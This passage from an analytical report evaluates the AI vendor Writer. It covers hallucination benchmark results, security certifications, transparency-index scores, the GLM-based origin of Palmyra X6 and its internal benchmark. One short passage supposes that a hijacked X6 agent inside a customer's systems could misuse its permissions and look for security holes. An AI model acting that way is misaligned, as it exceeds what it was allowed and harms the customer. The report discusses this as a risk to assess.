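Doing well on one of the two main measures can mean doing badly on the other. A model that always attempts an answer will cope well with typos and bad scans, but will invent something when it has no report to work from. Always declining would prevent this but make the model useless. o3-mini was the most robust of the 24 models, yet it failed 41% of the cases in which it should have declined. Palmyra-Fin had the lowest failure rate in those cases, at 20%, but failed at least one version of 17% of the questions. That is probably a good trade-off for a bank, because an employee can rephrase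 a question that the model refused but may not notice an invented figure.

However, the trade-off isn't consistent across models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both scored 0.85 for robustness, but GPT-4o scored 0.47 for grounding and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.79. Kamble and colleagues say the supposed link between robustness and poor grounding needs more research.

Palmyra-Fin's lead over o3-mini is large, but its lead over Qwen is not. The difference in grounding between Palmyra-Fin and Qwen amounts to about four responses out of 440. The combined score also deliberately gives more weight to grounding. With robustness R and grounding G, the formula that the researchers used is:

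Combined score = 1.25 × R × G ÷ (0.25 × G + R)

If both measures had equal weight, Qwen would overtake Palmyra-Fin for first place, with a score of about 0.82 to Palmyra-Fin's 0.81. Palmyra-Fin would still be well ahead of o3-mini, at 0.71. Writer also designed the benchmark on which its model came first and used a language model as the judge, but it published the dataset and grading prompts, so others can repeat the test.

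Palmyra-Fin failed about a third of the time when the report was missing, which was its worst result and may be the one that matters most to customers. Software can catch a failed upload before the question reaches the model, as the researchers point out, but it can't easily tell that a user has attached the wrong report. Every model was also worse at declining writing tasks, such as a blog post, than at declining questions. Palmyra-Fin's grounding score fell to 0.65 on writing tasks and o3-mini's to 0.27. The researchers suggest asking for the facts first and then the blog post, but they did not test this.

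These results are now mostly of historical interest. FailSafeQA came out two months before Palmyra X5, so it doesn't cover X5 or X6. Writer's *Agent Library migration & deprecation* lists `palmyra-fin`, presumably the same model or a close relative, as deprecated. Writer gave customers until 30 September 2026 to move affected agents.

Before releasing X5, Writer gave access to one named outside group, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models use software tools correctly. That is a different skill from declining to invent an answer. Writer also hired an unnamed outside party to assess bias and other risks.

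A customer can run its own version of FailSafeQA in an afternoon by asking an agent, for example, 50 questions whose answers are in the customer's files and 50 whose answers are not. It can then count the wrong answers in the first group and the invented answers in the second, a count that product demonstrations typically leave out.

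## Certifications, disclosures and the comparison with frontier labs

Few buyers will run such tests before signing a contract. Most first ask for independently verified credentials, and Writer has several.

### What the auditors examined

| Credential | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether controls for security, availability and confidentiality worked over a period |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the company manages information security |
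| ISO/IEC 27701 | How it manages personal data |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How it manages the development and use of AI |
| PCI | Protection of payment card data |
| "HIPAA Type 1" | Unclear; HIPAA is the US health privacy law |

For a SOC 2 report, an auditor tests whether a company followed its own controls. The auditor might pick 25 former employees and check that the company closed their accounts on time. Writer undergoes this examination every year for three of the five SOC 2 categories. It doesn't list the other two, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity covers whether a system handles data completely and accurately. It is the category closest to answer quality, though it suits payroll software better than a language model.

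Writer announced the three ISO certifications in May 2025, after audits by the compliance firm A-LIGN. Auditors for these certifications check that a company has identified its risks, made people responsible for them and followed its own procedures. Writer's announcement lists "highly accurate, reliable models" under ISO 42001, which overstates what the certification shows. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so two companies with very different hallucination rates could both be certified. The announcement also lists, under ISO 27701, Writer's promise not to train on customer data. The auditors may have checked that Writer has procedures for keeping that promise, which would give customers some assurance, but they probably didn't search the training data.

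The HIPAA claim is the weakest. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the law, does not recognise private certifications of compliance. HIPAA also has no "Type 1". Writer probably borrowed that term from auditing, where a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, without testing whether they work over time. A hospital should ask for the assessor's report. The hospital also needs a business associate agreement, the contract in which a vendor accepts HIPAA's duties for patients' data.

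None of these credentials measures whether a model's answers are true. Writer could pass every audit even if an agent misreported a contract's notice period, because the audits check things like whether logins are secure, servers are running and files are encrypted.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies, including Writer, Google and OpenAI, wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, from public information. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond and add information.

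Writer scored 72 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), second to IBM's 95 and far above the average of 40.69. It had scored 56 a year earlier. Of the nine companies in both editions, only Writer and IBM improved.

| Measure | Writer | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total out of 100 | 72 | 46 | 41 | 35 |
| Compute | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Usage data | 100% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
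| Monitoring after release | 86% | 57% | 43% | 71% |
| Risks | 40% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Mitigations in the model | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

On average, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could disclose things they had never published. This may inflate Writer's score relative to Anthropic's, but not relative to Google's or OpenAI's.

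The index measures disclosure, not safety, and a company can earn a point by admitting it lacks a safeguard. Writer earned points for saying it had no bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report flaws), no access programme for researchers and no watermark on X5's output, though it has since introduced watermarks. At least nine of Writer's 72 points came from saying that it lacked a practice or the relevant information, or from not disclosing it. Without those nine, Writer would still have scored 63, well ahead of the frontier labs.

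Writer's perfect score for usage data shows that a point can mean little. Writer gave no figures for four of the five indicators. For the fifth, data retention, it answered that "the model does not retain any user data". Stanford CRFM took this to mean that the company retains none, but the platform stores customer data.

The researchers also gave Writer full marks for compute, although its figures seem inconsistent. Writer said that the final training run for X5 took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) and 340,000 hours of chip time. Each chip would have had to average about 980 trillion operations a second, which is almost the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100 at the usual 16-bit precision. Training runs rarely reach much more than half of that maximum. Writer also said in one answer that it had used a mix of H100s and older, slower A100s, and in the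 next that it had used 512 H100s. Training at lower precision could explain the speed, but at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

Writer's clearest gap is in risk. It named the risks it considered but, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs, published no test results. Its answers on mitigations also contradict each other. Writer said it used fine-tuning and human feedback to reduce risks, but when asked how well those methods worked, it replied, "We do not mitigate risk in this way." Writer probably made a mistake on the form, since companies earn a point on this indicator if they truthfully give that answer.

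Writer did better on monitoring. Users can flag an output as inaccurate or inappropriate, and a team reviews an anonymised copy, normally within 30 days. That could be a long wait if an agent is giving customers the wrong refund policy, though Writer says it handles some cases sooner. A committee of research, security, privacy and legal staff meets every quarter to review risks. Outsiders can report security flaws, and Writer says that in practice it doesn't take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, although it has no formal policy.

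Writer has one acceptable use policy for all regions and enforces it through automated checks and human review. It doesn't publish how many violations it finds or what it does about them.

### Writer's case against general-purpose labs

Writer argues on its Trust page that companies should choose one integrated platform instead of "stitching together your own stack" of third-party models, retrieval tools and interfaces. It says an integrated platform reduces risk and gives the customer more control. Its other main selling point is that it builds its own models.

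In the Fortune article *I've read over 100 AI requests for proposals from major companies*, Writer's chief executive, Habib (2024), divided responsibility for AI into four areas (data, models, systems and operations) and shared it among vendors, their business customers and governments. For bias, for example, a vendor should explain how it tests its models, and a customer should decide how much error it can tolerate. She did not criticise any frontier lab by name. The division is sensible, but Writer puts more of the burden on customers in its answers to Stanford CRFM, which say that X5 is "offered as is" and that downstream users are accountable for using it responsibly.

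The argument for integration is partly right. A company without many engineers gets one contract, one set of permissions and one place to review what its agents do. However, Writer's own product also depends on several vendors. Amazon and Microsoft run three of Writer's four guardrails, and other companies store and process customers' data. Since August 2026, customers have also been able to run Writer's ready-made agent on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so choosing Writer no longer rules out using the labs' models.

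Writer's promise not to train on customer data is also similar to what the frontier labs offer businesses. Anthropic makes a similar promise to its commercial customers. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms ruled out training on customers' data unless they opted in, and Google Cloud's required the customer's permission or instruction. Writer's promise is slightly stricter because it makes no exception for customers who give permission. The labs train on some conversations from their consumer apps, which is probably why many buyers worry. For most companies, an employee pasting a contract into a personal chatbot account is a bigger risk than using a lab's services under business terms.

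### Where Palmyra X6 came from

Writer's claim to build its own models has weakened. The company told Stanford CRFM that it had not derived X5 from any other model. For X6, Writer took a finished model, GLM 5.2, and trained it further for work inside its agent. SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) identifies GLM's developer as Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI.

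Z.ai released GLM 5.2's weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Writer can therefore modify the model and sell access to the result, and Z.ai can't withdraw Writer's access. That gives Writer much of the practical control it advertises. But Z.ai has not disclosed GLM 5.2's training data, so Writer probably can't tell a hospital whether the base model learned from patients' records. Writer's partial answers about X5's data don't help with that question.

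Ofonagoro points out in *A New, Cheaper Chinese AI Model Puts New Pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic* that companies can run GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, on their own infrastructure. Using it therefore doesn't require sending data to China. Writer could do the same on American servers, but it didn't state in its launch announcement where it hosts X6, and its April list of subprocessors predates the model. A buyer that needs US hosting should have the location written into its contract.

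Moving the model to another country doesn't change what it learned, though. Writer says X6 was the least politically biased model it tested, but its announcement gives no scores or method. A test based on American party politics could miss a tendency to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. A company that publishes material about Taiwan, for example, has reason to test for that itself.

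### The EU code and the compute threshold

On 1 August 2025, Writer signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *WRITER signs on to the EU's Code of Practice* (Reynolds, 2025) presented the signing as part of Writer's commitment to trust. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed.

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Writer said in August 2025 that all its models were below that line. It estimated X5's compute with a standard formula:

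Compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token. With 50 billion of them and 4 trillion tokens, training compute comes to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold. Writer's total including experiments was 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold, but most of the experiments probably don't count because the threshold applies to the compute used to train the model itself.

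X6 may be much closer to the threshold. Writer made its statement a year before releasing X6, and the launch announcement gives no compute figure. GLM 5.2 builds on GLM-5, an earlier model with 40 billion active parameters that Z.ai trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, also from DeepLearning.AI. The same formula gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that first stage alone. Later training by Z.ai and Writer combined would have to add nearly half that amount to cross the threshold. That may not have happened, but Writer should publish an estimate for X6, as it did for X5.

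### Testing for catastrophic misuse

Writer listed four areas of risk for X5: bias and discrimination, misinformation and harmful content, explainability, and privacy and security. The list doesn't mention biological weapons, and it's unclear whether "security" includes helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic and OpenAI test for both dangers and publish results. Wan and colleagues note that several companies said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before release.

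Leaving these dangers off the list was reasonable for X5, a model for businesses trained with far less compute than the leading labs were using. It is harder to justify for X6. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that GLM 5.2 matched Mythos at finding software bugs. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

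Outside attackers can download GLM 5.2 themselves, so Writer adds little to the danger they pose. The greater concern is that a hijacked agent running on X6 inside a customer's systems might be able to look for security holes as well as misuse its permissions. Writer's announcement reports a test for political bias but none for hacking, so customers can't tell whether Writer's extra training made X6 better or worse at it.

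### How X6 scored on Writer's own test

Writer built an internal evaluation from tasks its customers perform. It covers nine capabilities, including grounding and retrieval, tool use, content generation and brand voice.

| Model | Average score out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.77 |

X6's lead over the two Claude models is too small to mean much. The announcement doesn't say how many tasks Writer used. If there were 1,000, each marked pass or fail, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 0.03 between two equally good models. Writer also designed the test and trained X6 to do well at the capabilities it measures. That makes the result more relevant to Writer's customers than a public benchmark, but less useful for judging the models in general.

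The most important omission is a score for the original GLM 5.2, without which nobody outside Writer can tell how much Writer's training improved the model. The announcement also gives no separate score for grounding, the capability that matters most to a buyer worried about hallucinations, and an average of nine capabilities could hide a poor grounding score.

Writer also left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Asokan reports that a public leaderboard for web development ranked Fable 5 first, ahead of GLM 5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since August, so the table no longer shows how X6 compares with the best available models.

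Writer's stronger argument for X6 is its price, $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. The announcement lists Opus 4.8 at $15 and $75, but SiliconANGLE gives $3 and $15, the prices Writer lists for Sonnet. X6 is cheaper either way, but it costs more than GLM 5.2, which Z.ai sells for $1.40 and $4.40. The missing baseline score would help a buyer decide whether X6 is worth the extra cost.
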